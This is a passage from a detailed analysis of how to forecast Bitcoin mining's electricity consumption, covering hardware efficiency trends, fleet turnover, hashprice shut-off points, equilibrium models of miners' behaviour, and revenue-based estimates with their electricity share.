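| Standard deviation of the error | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Median forecast (J/TH) | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 80% range (J/TH) | 4.3 to 9.7 | 0.33 to 5.8 |

The top of the 2028 range is slightly worse than a machine already on sale, so in practice the range stops at 9.45 J/TH. At ten years, uncertainty about the drift contributes 16.7 of the 26.7 in the first row. For a forecast that long, knowing whether J/TH will keep falling by 17.5% a year is therefore more useful than details about the next model.

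The model has not been tested on energy per hash, but we can check it by forecasting from an earlier date. In March 2020, a forecaster using the hardware released since September 2014 would have found a drift of −0.33 a year and predicted a median of about 4 J/TH for April 2026, with an 80% range of roughly 0.8 to 20 J/TH. The actual figure of 9.45 J/TH falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for the model. The median was too low by a factor of 2.3.

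The rate of improvement had already slowed, and it may be slowing again. If the A4 Ultra Hydro is still the best machine available, J/TH fell by only 21% from the end of 2024 to late 2026, or 11.3% a year. At that pace the best machine of 2036 would use 2.8 J/TH, close to the 3.3 that two more IBM-sized steps would give. Farmer and Lafond also found that progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. About 3 J/TH is therefore a better central guess for 2036 than the model's 1.4, though the model's range is still a reasonable guide to the uncertainty.

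### From the best machine to the fleet

Old machines stay in use for years after better ones appear. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Energy Consumption May Plateau by Next Halving* illustrates this with Bitmain's S19 series, which came out in 2020 at about 30 J/TH. Coin Metrics estimates that Bitcoin's mining fleet averaged 58 J/TH in December 2020, 33.7 in May 2023 and 31.2 in November 2024. More than four years after the launch, the average machine was still slightly less efficient than an S19 Pro.

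Coin Metrics' 2024 figure is probably too high, but other estimates also show a long lag. The Cambridge index fell below 30 J/TH around the end of 2023, nearly four years after the launch. Wang reports a J.P. Morgan estimate of 21.5 J/TH for the third quarter of 2025, which was still above the 20.8 J/TH of the S19 XP Hydro from 2022.

As a rule of thumb, the fleet uses about twice as much energy per guess as the best machine on sale. The ratio was 1.9 in December 2020 on Coin Metrics' figures and 2.0 at the end of 2024 on Cambridge's, and it is now between 2.0 and 2.3. The fleet average and the best machine's figure are easy to confuse. EPRI's *Cryptocurrency's Energy Paradox*, published in March 2025, gives about 30 J/TH for miners with the latest technology, when the best machine in Cambridge's data already used 12. The opposite mistake, treating the whole fleet as if it were as efficient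 as the best machine, would give about half the true consumption.

A short calculation turns a path for new machines into one for the fleet:

fleet next year = fleet this year × (1 − s) + new machines × s

The share of next year's hashrate that comes from machines installed during the year is s = (g + d) ÷ (1 + g), where g is the fraction by which the hashrate grows and d is the fraction of the old hashrate that miners retire. Growth speeds up turnover because miners add new machines beyond those that replace retired ones.

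The retirement rate d is hard to estimate. Neumueller found that academic papers often assumed machines last a year and a half or less, while industry estimates were usually three to five years. Cambridge's surveys put fleet efficiency at 28.2 J/TH in June 2024 and imply about 19 J/TH in December 2025. The hashrate roughly doubled over that period. If the new machines averaged 14.5 J/TH, miners retired about 24% of the old hashrate a year, which fits a machine life of around four years, within the industry range.

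The table below assumes that miners replace 25% of the hashrate each year and that the total stays flat. The fleet averages 20 J/TH in 2026. New machines start at 12 J/TH because many buyers choose cheaper models than the A4 Ultra Hydro. MicroBT's latest range, for example, runs from 12.5 to 14.5 J/TH, according to TheEnergyMag's *MicroBT Unveils M70 Series Featuring 12.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025). On the 17.5% path, new machines use 9.9 J/TH in 2027, so the fleet averages 20 × 0.75 + 9.9 × 0.25 ≈ 17.5 J/TH.

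| Yearly fall in new machines' J/TH | New machines, 2028 | Fleet, 2028 | New machines, 2036 | Fleet, 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (slow end of the 2036 range) | 10.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| 11.3% (pace since the end of 2024) | 9.5 | 15.6 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 17.5% (pace since 2020) | 8.2 | 15.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 28.6% (fast end of the 2036 range) | 6.1 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The four paths differ by almost a factor of two in the efficiency of new machines in 2028, but by only 12% in the efficiency of the fleet. The speed of replacement matters more. On the 17.5% path, the 2028 fleet would average 16.9 J/TH if miners retired 15% of the old hashrate a year, and 12.8 J/TH if they retired 40%.

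The calculation also assumes that miners retire machines of average efficiency, but they tend to switch off the least efficient ones first. If the quarter of the hashrate that they retired in 2027 averaged 30 J/TH, the fleet would reach 15.0 J/TH that year instead of 17.5. This extra gain shrinks as the oldest machines disappear.

The 2036 forecast depends mostly on the pace of improvement, and the fleet average for that year varies almost fourfold across the table. An error in today's average matters less over time. If the fleet now averages 22 J/TH instead of 20, the 2028 average should be 1.1 J/TH higher, but the 2036 average only about 0.1 J/TH higher.

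## Forecasting the next two years from the machines in place

New hardware makes little difference to a two-year forecast, because most of the hashrate in late 2028 will probably come from machines that miners already own or have ordered. The number of those machines that miners keep running can change within weeks and depends mainly on the coin's price.

A fleet-based forecast takes four steps:

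1. Start from the current hashrate, averaged over at least 2,016 blocks, and divide it into groups of machines by J/TH.
2. Add the machines that miners have on order and can install by the forecast date.
3. Assume a coin price, work out the shut-off point and remove the machines above it.
4. Multiply the remaining hashrate by its average J/TH, then add site overhead.

Nobody publishes a total for step 2. Listed companies disclose many of their orders, but private firms run much of the network, so a forecaster usually has to assume a replacement rate, such as 25% of the hashrate a year. Step 3 causes the largest errors.

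### When a machine stops paying for its electricity

Hashprice is mining income per unit of hashrate, usually quoted as the dollars that one petahash per second (PH/s) earns in a day. After the difficulty adjustment of 27 November 2026, BTC Mining Markets expected one PH/s to earn 0.00043594 BTC a day, including fees. At that day's bitcoin price of $59,864, the hashprice was $26.10.

An Antminer S19 Pro runs at 110 TH/s, or 0.11 PH/s, so it earned $2.87 a day. At 30 J/TH it draws 3.3 kilowatts and uses 79.2 kWh a day, which cost $3.96 at five cents per kWh. Its owner therefore lost $1.09 a day and would have needed power at 3.6 cents per kWh to break even.

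The size of the machine cancels out of this calculation. One PH/s of machines at 30 J/TH draws 30 kilowatts, and one PH/s at 15 J/TH draws 15, so Cambridge's shut-off formula reduces to:

shut-off point in J/TH = hashprice ÷ (24 hours × electricity price per kWh)

The table applies the formula to three dates. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin Miners Back at Survival Mode — Again* (2025) put the hashprice at about $42 in early November 2025, and ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) put it near $32 in late July 2026.

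| Hashprice ($ per PH/s per day) | Shut-off at 4 cents (J/TH) | At 5 cents | At 6 cents | At 8 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (November 2025) | 43.8 | 35.0 | 29.2 | 21.9 |
| 32 (July 2026) | 33.3 | 26.7 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| 26.10 (27 November 2026) | 27.2 | 21.7 | 18.1 | 13.6 |

In November 2025, a miner paying five cents per kilowatt-hour could run an S19 Pro at a profit. A year later, the same miner could barely make a profit with a machine of the fleet's average efficiency.

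The asset manager CoinShares made a similar calculation in March 2026. According to Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Miners Are Under Heavy Profit Pressure, CoinShares Finds*, it estimated that at a hashprice of $30 and electricity at six cents per kWh, machines less efficient than an S19 XP lost money, and that these made up 15 to 20% of the world's fleet. The formula gives a shut-off point of 20.8 J/TH at those prices, close to the S19 XP's efficiency of about 21.5 J/TH.

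### From one machine to the whole fleet

Removing every machine above the shut-off point takes out too many, because each one that stops lowers the difficulty and so raises the hashprice for the rest. The forecaster has to find the hashrate at which the least efficient remaining machine breaks even.

Suppose, for illustration, that today's fleet consists of 350 EH/s at 14 J/TH, 450 EH/s at 19 J/TH and 238 EH/s at 30 J/TH, for an average of 19.8 J/TH. The 30 J/TH machines still run because their owners pay 3.5 cents per kWh for power, while everyone else pays 5 cents. Over the next year, miners will install another 150 EH/s at 12 J/TH.

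If all 1,188 EH/s ran with the coin at $60,000, the hashprice would be $22.86. The 30 J/TH machines, which make up 238 EH/s of that total, break even at $25.20, so some would shut down. Once 110 EH/s of them had stopped, the network would be down to 1,078 EH/s and the hashprice would be back at $25.20, where the other 128 EH/s just break even. A forecaster who removed all 238 EH/s would put the hashrate 12% too low.

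| Case | Hashrate (EH/s) | Fleet average (J/TH) | Annualised use with 10% overhead (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,038 | 19.8 | 198 |
| One year on, coin at $90,000 | 1,188 | 18.8 | 216 |
| One year on, coin at $60,000 | 1,078 | 17.7 | 184 |
| One year on, coin at $45,000 | 893 | 15.9 | 137 |
| As above at $60,000, but with the subsidy halved | 599 | 14.3 | 83 |

A 50% higher price raises consumption by only 17%, because every machine is already running and new ones take months to arrive. A 25% lower price cuts it by 26%. The real response would be smoother, since electricity prices vary continuously from site to site.

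The last row matters because a two-year forecast made now runs past the April 2028 halving. The row overstates the fall in energy use, since miners will have more efficient machines by then and the price may be higher. Still, the Cambridge index fell by about a quarter in the three months after the 2024 halving. A forecast for December 2028 therefore needs a separate calculation for the months after the halving, because a smooth trend line would miss the drop.

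### Why hashrate lags behind the price

The shut-off calculation leaves out what the machine cost. Its owner has already spent that money and can't recover it by switching off.

CleanSpark, a listed American mining company, mined at a loss in the period to June 2026 but would have lost more by switching off. *Bitcoin Miners Turn to AI as Difficulty Squeezes Profit* (Jones, 2026) takes the figures from the company's filing. CleanSpark earned $71,692 per bitcoin and spent $44,406 on energy, so each coin brought in $27,286 more than the power used to mine it. With depreciation, the accounting charge for wear and ageing, its direct cost was $96,277 per bitcoin, and by that measure it lost $24,585 on each one.

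Miners buy machines when they expect income to cover both the purchase price and the electricity, but they keep running the ones they own as long as income covers the electricity. When income is between those two levels, they neither buy machines nor switch them off, so the coin's price can move a long way without changing the hashrate much.

Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, model miners' decisions to buy machines and use the model to predict hashrate from the coin's price. They define *P*, the income per unit of hashrate, as the network's total income *R* divided by its hashrate *Q*. They assume that *R* moves randomly around a growth trend, that anyone can buy a machine, and that machines have no resale value outside mining. They also assume that the costs of buying and running a unit of hashrate both fall at a steady rate *a* as technology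 improves.

When P is high enough for a new machine to pay for itself, miners buy. Their purchases raise the difficulty and push P back down, so P never rises above a ceiling, and the ceiling falls at the rate a. The hashrate then follows a simple rule:

hashrate today = the larger of yesterday's hashrate and (R today ÷ ceiling today)

The ceiling at the start is:

ceiling = β(r − α)/(β − 1) × (I + C/r)

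β = [σ²/2 − α − a + √((α + a − σ²/2)² + 2σ²(a + r))] ÷ σ²

Here r is the interest rate miners use to discount future income, α is the expected growth of R and σ is its volatility. I is the price of a unit of hashrate, and C/r is the cost of powering it forever, discounted to today. With the values for 2014 to 2017 (r = 0.10, α = 0.46, σ² = 0.54, a = 0.76), β is about 0.75 and the ceiling is 1.06 × (I + C/r) a year. Miners bought a new machine only when a year's income at the starting rate would exceed its lifetime cost. They needed such a fast return because they expected rivals with better machines to erode their income.

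Prat and Walter tested the model on 2011 to early 2013, when miners mostly used graphics cards, and on October 2014 to March 2017, when they used specialised chips. They left out the transition between these periods because technology was improving far faster than the model's steady rate allows. By fitting only a and the ceiling, they closely reproduced the hashrate's path in both periods. They also fitted the model to the early part of the second period and predicted the rest well.

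That test covered only 30 months, and the model was given the actual coin price throughout. It shows that hashrate follows from price, so it helps only forecasters who already have a price forecast. The fit was worse around the July 2016 halving, which miners in the model don't anticipate, and after sudden price jumps, when real miners had to wait for hardware deliveries. In the published version, Prat and Walter (2021) add that miners spent a significant share of their rewards on equipment, as expected if they compete for income as the model assumes.

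### Adding the off switch

Under the rule above, forecast hashrate can never fall. Applied to the past year, the rule would have kept the forecast at the October 2025 peak of about 1,116 EH/s, which was 25% too high by mid-June 2026.

Dai, Kou and colleagues (2021), in *Bitcoin Mining and Electricity Consumption*, added an option to switch machines off for good. A further version also assumes that some miners keep buying whatever the market does. They fitted each model to 20 months of data, predicted the next three months, and repeated this five times. Converting their published scores into typical percentage errors, on the assumption that they scored one value per day, gives:

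| Three months predicted | Buying only | Buying and switching off | With steady buying added |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2020 | 40% | 17% | 8% |
| August to November 2020 | 43% | 40% | 11% |
| November 2020 to February 2021 | 162% | 162% | 79% |
| February to May 2021 | 155% | 155% | 27% |
| May to August 2021 | 66% | 66% | 66% |

These are large errors for a three-month forecast, especially since the models again used actual income for the months they predicted. Dai and colleagues blame a shortage of machines when the coin's price soared in early 2021, and then China's ban, which no model of miners' profits would have predicted.

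The steady buying explains most of the improvement, but it is close to a built-in growth trend. Compounded over a year, the fitted rates would raise the hashrate by 72 to 139% before any machines are switched off. Those rates suited 2020 and 2021, when the network was mostly growing, but would probably have made a forecast for 2026 too high. For a forecast made today, the shut-off calculation and a cautious estimate of deliveries look safer than either model's fitted numbers.

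### The December 2024 plateau forecast

Miner Weekly, a newsletter that uses data from TheEnergyMag, published a fleet-based forecast in December 2024. It started from Coin Metrics' figures for November, 731 EH/s and 31.2 J/TH, which multiply to 22.8 GW. Machines like the 15 J/TH Antminer S21 series were replacing older ones, so the newsletter expected the fleet to reach 20 J/TH by 2028. Its own earlier estimate put the hashrate at 1,200 EH/s by the April 2028 halving:

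1,200 EH/s × 20 J/TH = 24,000 MW = 24 GW, or about 210 TWh a year

On these figures, hashrate would grow about 16% a year while J/TH fell about 12% a year, so power use would rise only 5% over more than three years. The newsletter concluded that consumption might plateau or even decline.

The conclusion depends on the starting figure, and the nonce-based 31.2 J/TH was probably too high. Cambridge's estimate for that month, excluding overhead, was about 18.9 GW. The 24 GW figure is 27% higher than that, which most people wouldn't call a plateau. The newsletter used 21.8 GW, the midpoint of the two published estimates, but only Cambridge's included overhead.

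The hashrate then grew much faster than forecast. According to *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026), by the investment firm VanEck, the 30-day average hashrate peaked on 11 November 2025 and was 964 EH/s in May 2026, 13.2% below that peak. The peak was therefore about 1,110 EH/s. In one year, the hashrate had risen by four-fifths of the projected increase.

The coin's price had already turned. It reached $126,000 in October 2025 and later fell to $60,000, according to Schwab Asset Management's *Bitcoin Mining Economics and the Pivot to AI*. Difficulty, which EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) tracks to early November 2026, followed it down:

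| Adjustment | Difficulty (trillion) | Implied hashrate (EH/s) | Change from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 155.97 | 1,116 | |
| Mid-June 2026 | 124.93 | 894 | −19.9% |
| 25 July 2026 | 126.23 | 904 | −19.1% |
| 29 October 2026 | 148.36 | 1,062 | −4.9% |
| 14 November 2026 | 134.82 | 965 | −13.6% |
| 27 November 2026 | 145.09 | 1,039 | −7.0% |

The 19.9% fall was at the June low, not in late July as ChinaTechNews reports. According to the article, it was the third deepest fall since specialised chips took over, after those that followed China's 2021 ban and the 2018 slump. Some miners also moved their sites to AI computing, but it is unclear how much of the fall this explains.

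| | Hashrate (EH/s) | Fleet (J/TH) | Machines only (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2028 | 1,200 | 20 | 24.0 |
| December 2025, from Cambridge's preliminary figure | about 1,120 | about 19 | 21.7 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,038 | 19 to 21.5 | 19.7 to 22.3 |

Consumption has so far stayed below 24 GW, and the forecast may yet turn out close. But both the hashrate and the efficiency came near the values forecast for 2028 more than two years early. Another year of growth like 2025's would have taken consumption well past 24 GW. A fall in the coin's price prevented this, and the forecast did not take price into account.

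### How near-term forecasts go wrong

Price shocks cause the largest errors in these forecasts. In Prat and Walter's data for 2014 to 2017, miners' income had a volatility of about 73% a year. At that volatility, an 80% range for income one year ahead would run from roughly 0.4 to 2.5 times today's level. Bitcoin has probably become less volatile since, but a forecast built on a single price still leaves out most of the uncertainty.

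Some analysts estimate the change in difficulty directly from the change in price. J.P. Morgan found that over six months difficulty fell by about 0.62% for each 1% fall in price, according to Value the Markets' *Bitcoin Mining Faces Hardships as Profitability Declines*. The price halved after October 2025, which at that ratio implies a fall in difficulty of about 31%, but the actual fall was 20%. Between 29 October and 14 November 2026 the price fell by 21%, which implies a 13% fall in difficulty, but the actual fall was 9%. The ratio isn't constant because it depends on how many machines are near their shut-off point. Most machines still had a comfortable margin in late 2025, but many had almost none by late 2026, which may be why hashrate then responded within two weeks.

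Extrapolating hashrate fails when the trend reverses. Hashrate rose by about 52% from November 2024 to November 2025. Another year at that pace would have brought it to about 1,690 EH/s in November 2026, 63% above the actual level. Extrapolating in June 2026 could have produced a forecast that was too low, because difficulty rose by 19% over the next four months.

Forecasts that assume miners upgrade instantly are too low. For example, a forecast that the whole fleet would match the S21 Pro's 15 J/TH by the end of 2025 would have given about 147 TWh a year even with the correct hashrate, compared with Cambridge's estimate of 190.

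Shutting down old machines, however, improves the fleet's average efficiency faster than purchases alone. In April 2026, ForkLog quoted figures from Hashrate Index, a mining data service, showing that the network's hashrate had fallen 5.8% in a quarter to 1,004 EH/s, with 252 EH/s of old hardware offline. The fall was only about 62 EH/s, so if all those shutdowns happened in that quarter, miners also added about 190 EH/s of other machines. The estimates of 19 to 21.5 J/TH date from 2025, before most of these shutdowns, so the average today is probably nearer 19 J/TH or below it.

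### Early signs of a wrong forecast

Hashprice is the earliest warning sign because it changes daily with the coin's price. When Miner Weekly reported a hashprice of $42 on 6 November 2025, the 30-day average hashrate was still days away from its peak. The newsletter said miners often start to unplug machines at $40. That was a fair guide for the 2025 fleet, but any fixed dollar level goes out of date as machines improve. A year later, the network was still running at about 1,038 EH/s with the hashprice at $26.10. Comparing the hashprice with the shut-off points of the main machine types avoids this problem.

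Difficulty confirms a change in computing power after about two weeks. An adjustment of about 2% may be chance, while one of 9% is almost certainly real, though it can reverse. After difficulty fell on 14 November 2026, some computing power came back even as the price kept falling. Difficulty then rose, which helped cut the hashprice to $26.10, from the $29.36 that 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026) reports for 23 November. A run of adjustments in one direction is better evidence of a lasting change. By 25 July, ChinaTechNews had counted nine downward adjustments in 2026.

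Machine prices show what miners plan to install. Dai and colleagues found that the manufacturer Bitmain's price per TH/s fell by about 23% a year from September 2018 to May 2021, with a 95% confidence range of 10 to 34%. A much faster fall suggests that miners have stopped ordering and that the hashrate added in step 2 is too high. Rising prices point to a shortage like that of early 2021, when miners wanted more machines than they could get. In a shortage, the machines on order will still arrive, but the forecaster should add them several months later.

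## Why better hardware need not lower long-run consumption

A forecaster can't base an estimate for more than five years ahead on today's machines, because miners will have replaced most of them by then. Miners' income is a better starting point, because over several years it limits how much electricity they can buy. More efficient hardware has no effect on consumption in the simplest version of this method and a small effect in a more realistic one.

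### From income to electricity

Miners' total income in dollars depends on the coin's price and on fees, however many machines they run. Anyone can buy machines and compete for it. As in Prat and Walter's model, miners keep buying until another machine would not earn back what it costs to buy and run. When costs exceed income, miners stop replacing machines and switch some off. Over several years, total costs should therefore move towards total income.

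If miners spend all their income and a known share of it goes on electricity, dividing that spending by the price of power gives the amount they use:

consumption = income × electricity share ÷ price of electricity

Suppose miners earn $10 billion a year, spend 60% of it on electricity and pay $50 per MWh. Their $6 billion buys 120 TWh a year, a constant draw of 13.7 GW. That power supports about 685 EH/s if their machines average 20 J/TH, and about 1,370 EH/s if they average 10 J/TH. With the more efficient machines, difficulty doubles and blocks still arrive every ten minutes. The network uses 120 TWh a year either way, because that figure depends only on miners' revenue, the share they spend on electricity and the price they pay for it.

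The income in this example is realistic. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* put the hashprice at about $25.70 on 30 November 2026, which comes to roughly $9.7 billion a year for the whole network.

Zade, Myklebost and colleagues (2019), in *Is Bitcoin the Only Problem?*, trace the method of estimating energy use from miners' income to a 2015 model by Adam Hayes that left out the cost of machines. Alex de Vries objected to that omission and estimated that only about 60% of income went to electricity. Sedlmeir, Buhl and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption*, assumed that all income went to electricity, which gave an upper limit of about 120 TWh a year for early 2020. They concluded that more efficient hardware cannot reduce a proof-of-work network's consumption in the long run.

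That conclusion also requires the price of a machine per TH/s to halve along with its J/TH, because miners in the example spend $4 billion a year on things other than electricity, mostly machines, whether they run 685 or 1,370 EH/s. If the price doesn't halve, the electricity share changes and so does consumption.

### When costs and income differ

Analysts usually measure electricity's share of miners' costs and then apply it to miners' income. This overestimates energy use whenever miners make a profit. If miners in the example kept 10% of their income as profit, they would use 108 TWh instead of 120 TWh.

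Profits can last for months when machines are scarce. For 15 June 2021, during a shortage, Gonzalez-Barahona quotes estimates of 121 TWh a year from De Vries's revenue-based index and 90 TWh from the fleet-based Cambridge index. Miners were earning more than they could spend on mining, because manufacturers couldn't deliver enough machines and China's ban was forcing many existing ones offline.

Miners also have very different costs. CoinShares reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025 the mining company IREN spent $58,462 in cash for each bitcoin it mined, including $34,325 on electricity, while listed miners spent about $80,000 on average. Competition pushes the miners with the highest costs to break-even, but a company with costs like IREN's can stay profitable for as long as its cheap power lasts. Total costs therefore stay below total income, and the estimate is again too high.

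At the other extreme, *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025) gives the example of a new miner in France with 800 machines. On the paper's figures, the operation would earn only about €51,000 a month but spend €276,480 on electricity at €0.16 per kWh, which is 86% of its running costs. Miners like this never start, so the electricity prices that ordinary businesses pay are a poor guide to the price in the equation.

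The market for mining machines is much less competitive than mining. According to CryptoRank, Cambridge's 2024 survey found that Bitmain had 82% of the hardware market and the top three manufacturers had more than 99%. When mining is profitable, a dominant manufacturer can raise its prices and take much of the extra income. Competition among miners still drives their costs up to their income, but more of the money goes to Bitmain and less to power companies. An estimate of energy use that assumes electricity's normal share of costs is then too high. In a slump, manufacturers have to cut prices, and the same estimate is too low.

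Slow adjustment can raise or lower the estimate. *Green NFTs* (2022) applies the same reasoning to Ethereum when it still ran on proof of work, and assumes that miners can adjust their costs quickly because they have other sources of revenue. Ethereum miners used graphics cards, which have many uses, whereas Bitcoin miners use specialised chips with few other uses and keep running them as long as they cover the electricity bill.

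When the block reward halved in May 2020, the coin's price was roughly steady, so the equation implied that consumption should fall by almost half. Sedlmeir and colleagues found that the hashrate dropped significantly but was rising again a week later. Many machines must have been earning more than twice their electricity costs before the halving, so they could keep running afterwards.

*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports a hashprice of $19.04 on 6 December 2026, 27% below the record low of a week earlier. At five cents per kWh, an Antminer S21 XP (13.5 J/TH) earned $5.14 a day and used $4.37 of electricity, or 85% of its income. An older S19K Pro (23 J/TH) earned $2.28 and used $3.31. An estimate of energy use that assumes miners spend 60% of revenue on electricity would be far too low on such a day, because miners had not yet switched off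 machines that were losing money.

### How efficiency comes back in

Gonzalez-Barahona's 2021 paper offers a way to include the cost of machines. He defines the amortisation factor as a machine's purchase price divided by the electricity it will use before its owner retires it. It is therefore a cost per kWh, like the price of electricity, and the two can be added:

consumption = income ÷ (amortisation factor + price of electricity)

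The revenue equation is the same, with the electricity share written as electricity price ÷ (electricity price + amortisation factor). An Antminer S19j Pro cost €7,080 in June 2021 and would use 53,436 kWh over two years. Dividing the cost by the energy use gives an amortisation factor of €0.13 per kWh. At an electricity price of €0.03 per kWh, electricity would make up only 18% of the machine's lifetime cost. The much older S9 SE cost €829, which gives a factor of €0.04 per kWh and an electricity share of about 45%.

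The estimated maximum depends heavily on the formula. For conditions like those of June 2021, Gonzalez-Barahona calculated a maximum of 198 TWh a year by subtracting a fixed €5 billion of equipment costs from miners' income and assuming the rest was spent on electricity. But €5 billion a year would pay for only enough S19j Pros to use about 38 TWh. Using 198 TWh would take more than five times as many machines, and he left out the cost of the extra ones. His amortisation formula includes that cost and gives 67 TWh with the S19j Pro's factor.

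It is also a common mistake to hold electricity's share of miners' income fixed when power gets cheaper. Many miners have found electricity below five cents per kWh. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) describes them moving to Texas, Quebec, Ethiopia and Oman, while mining in Kazakhstan shrank after crackdowns and price rises. Subsidised power, or power stranded far from customers, makes an estimate based on $50 per MWh too low. In the example, cutting the price to $30 while keeping the share at 60% would raise consumption from 120 to 200 TWh. But machines don't get cheaper when power does. With other costs still at $33 per MWh, as the original 60% share implies, consumption would rise to only 158 TWh and electricity would take 47% of income.

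Stranded power is also often intermittent. If a miner can run machines only half the time and they last the same number of years, the equipment cost per MWh doubles to $67. With power at $30 per MWh, $10 billion of mining income would then cover 103 TWh, less than it would cover with grid power at $50.

The pace of progress affects the share through the life of the machines. A simple model shows how. Suppose a machine costs K times its yearly electricity bill, and its income falls at a steady rate a as better machines join the network. Its owner switches it off after T years, when its income no longer covers the power. If competition makes lifetime income equal to lifetime cost, then, measured in yearly electricity bills:

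(e^(aT) − 1) ÷ a = T + K

electricity share = T ÷ (T + K)

The table uses K = 1, so buying a machine costs as much as powering it for a year. It includes the four rates at which new machines' J/TH might fall, plus the very fast rate of 2011 to 2014. It assumes that income per machine falls at the same rate as J/TH.

| Yearly fall in J/TH and income per machine | Machine life (years) | Electricity share | Consumption on $10 billion at $50/MWh (TWh) |
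|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (2011 to 2014) | 0.8 | 46% | 91 |
| 28.6% | 2.1 | 68% | 136 |
| 17.5% | 2.9 | 75% | 149 |
| 11.3% | 3.8 | 79% | 158 |
| 4.7% | 6.1 | 86% | 172 |

When hardware improves quickly, machines become obsolete before they have used much electricity, so miners spend more of their income replacing them. When progress slows, machines run for longer and miners spend a larger share on electricity. Slower progress therefore raises electricity consumption for the same income. The model leaves out interest, repairs, rent and wages, so its shares are too high, but the direction of the effect is reliable.

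Suppose, in the same model, that a one-off improvement halves the energy new machines use per hash but leaves their price per TH/s unchanged, so that K rises from 1 to 2. On the 11.3% path, the electricity share falls from 79% to 72%, and consumption falls by about 9%, from 158 to 144 TWh. If the price per TH/s also halved, consumption would not fall.

### What share of income goes on electricity

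In *Bitcoin's future carbon footprint*, Qin, Klaaßen and colleagues (2020) estimated electricity's long-run share of mining costs. For each generation of Bitmain machines, they compared a year's electricity cost with a year's portion of the purchase price, including interest. Electricity averaged 60% of the total for machines released from 2016 onwards. They treated this share as constant because it had stayed within a range and because other energy-intensive activities, such as computing on ordinary processors and aluminium smelting, showed similar stability. Song and Aste also assumed that hardware and maintenance costs were proportional to energy costs.

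Comparisons with smelters are weak evidence, since a smelter doesn't become obsolete in a few years. The 60% electricity share also depends on the assumption that machines last 1.5 years, which Qin and colleagues took from interviews with miners. More recent figures suggest a life of about four years. Spreading the same purchase price over four years would cut the yearly equipment cost by 62.5% and raise the electricity share to 80%.

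Qin and colleagues tested shares from 50% to 70% and found that the choice affected cumulative emissions less than the growth rate of Bitcoin's total value did. They compared the effects of changing each by one percentage point, but an analyst could easily get the share wrong by 20 points. Using 70% instead of 50% raises forecast consumption for every year by 40%.

The 80% electricity share often quoted in industry surveys excludes the purchase of machines. Cambridge Judge Business School, for example, found that electricity made up over 80% of miners' cash operating costs. Putting 80% into the revenue equation would treat the machines as free. The survey figure does help estimate the costs that Qin and colleagues left out, since it implies that rent, wages and other cash costs add at most a quarter to the electricity bill. If miners spend $80 on electricity for every $20 on machines, and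 the full $20 on other cash costs, electricity makes up about 67% of the total.

Electricity's actual share of mining rewards can be very different in any one year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance compares electricity costs with mining rewards at a standard five cents per kWh. The table makes the same kind of comparison for several dates. The 2014 entry uses EPRI's price of six cents, and the last three assume 10% for site overhead.

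| Date | Electricity as a share of income | Figures used |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 15% | Electricity of $56 per coin, coin at $370 |
| End of 2024 | 60% | 183 TWh a year, income of $15.3 billion a year |
| Early November 2025 | 60 to 68% | Fleet at 19 to 21.5 J/TH, hashprice of $42 |
| 27 November 2026 | 96% | Fleet at 19 J/TH, hashprice of $26.10 |
| 6 December 2026 | 132% | Fleet at 19 J/TH, hashprice of $19.04 |

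A share above 100% means the average miner spends more on electricity than it earns, unless it pays less than five cents. A share that high can't last, because miners will shut down or the price will recover. The 15% figure for 2014 could not last either, because it depended on hardware that became obsolete within months.

For a long-run forecast, it is reasonable to assume that miners spend about 65% of their income on electricity, with a range of 50 to 80%. If they earn $10 billion a year and electricity costs $50 per MWh, they would use 130 TWh a year, with a range of 100 to 160 TWh. These figures are well below the fleet-based estimate for late November 2026, when miners had not yet adjusted to the fall in price.

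### Moving the cost from power to equipment

If consumption depends on the electricity share, a network could use less energy by making miners spend more on something else, an idea Gonzalez-Barahona calls "proof of cost". An attacker has to match the honest miners' spending, and he argues that spending on machines can deter an attack as well as spending on power. He also thought the amortisation factor was rising as machines became more specialised, but the 2021 prices he used came from a shortage. In the French example, machines cost about €1,000 and use 2,160 kWh a month, which gives a factor of only €0.02 per kWh over two years. That example is illustrative, but it suggests that the market is not moving towards proof of cost by itself.

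Dubrovsky, Ball and Penkovsky (2019), in *Optical Proof of Work*, proposed changing the mining puzzle to shift miners' costs from electricity to hardware. HeavyHash, their replacement for Bitcoin's hash function, puts a large matrix multiplication between ordinary hashing steps. Chips that compute with light can do this multiplication with very little electricity, but they are expensive to make. Dubrovsky and colleagues point out that using a simpler hash function on ordinary chips would save no energy, because miners would just make more guesses.

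One analysis of optical mining gives two conditions for large energy savings. Optical machines must have a lower total cost per guess than ordinary chips, or miners won't use them. Their ratio of equipment cost to electricity cost must also be about ten times that of existing machines. In the $10 billion example, equipment now makes up 40% of the cost and electricity 60%. A tenfold increase in the ratio would cut electricity's share to 13% and consumption from 120 to 26 TWh.

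Dubrovsky and colleagues also expect the network to be more stable, because miners with tiny electricity bills have no reason to switch off when the coin's price falls. When Bitcoin lost about 45% of its value in late 2018, by contrast, its hashrate fell from 60 to 35 EH/s.

The proposal has had no effect on Bitcoin's consumption. The 2019 prototype was a small optical chip attached to a hobbyist computer, built to test that the system worked end to end, so it gives no evidence on cost or energy per guess at scale. Bitcoin's users would also have to agree to a new hash function that would make every existing mining machine useless, which would give miners strong reasons to oppose it. The savings would also be smaller than they look, because the revenue equation leaves out the energy used to make chips. A forecaster can reasonably give such a switch a very low probability.

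### The record since 2014 and the rebound effect

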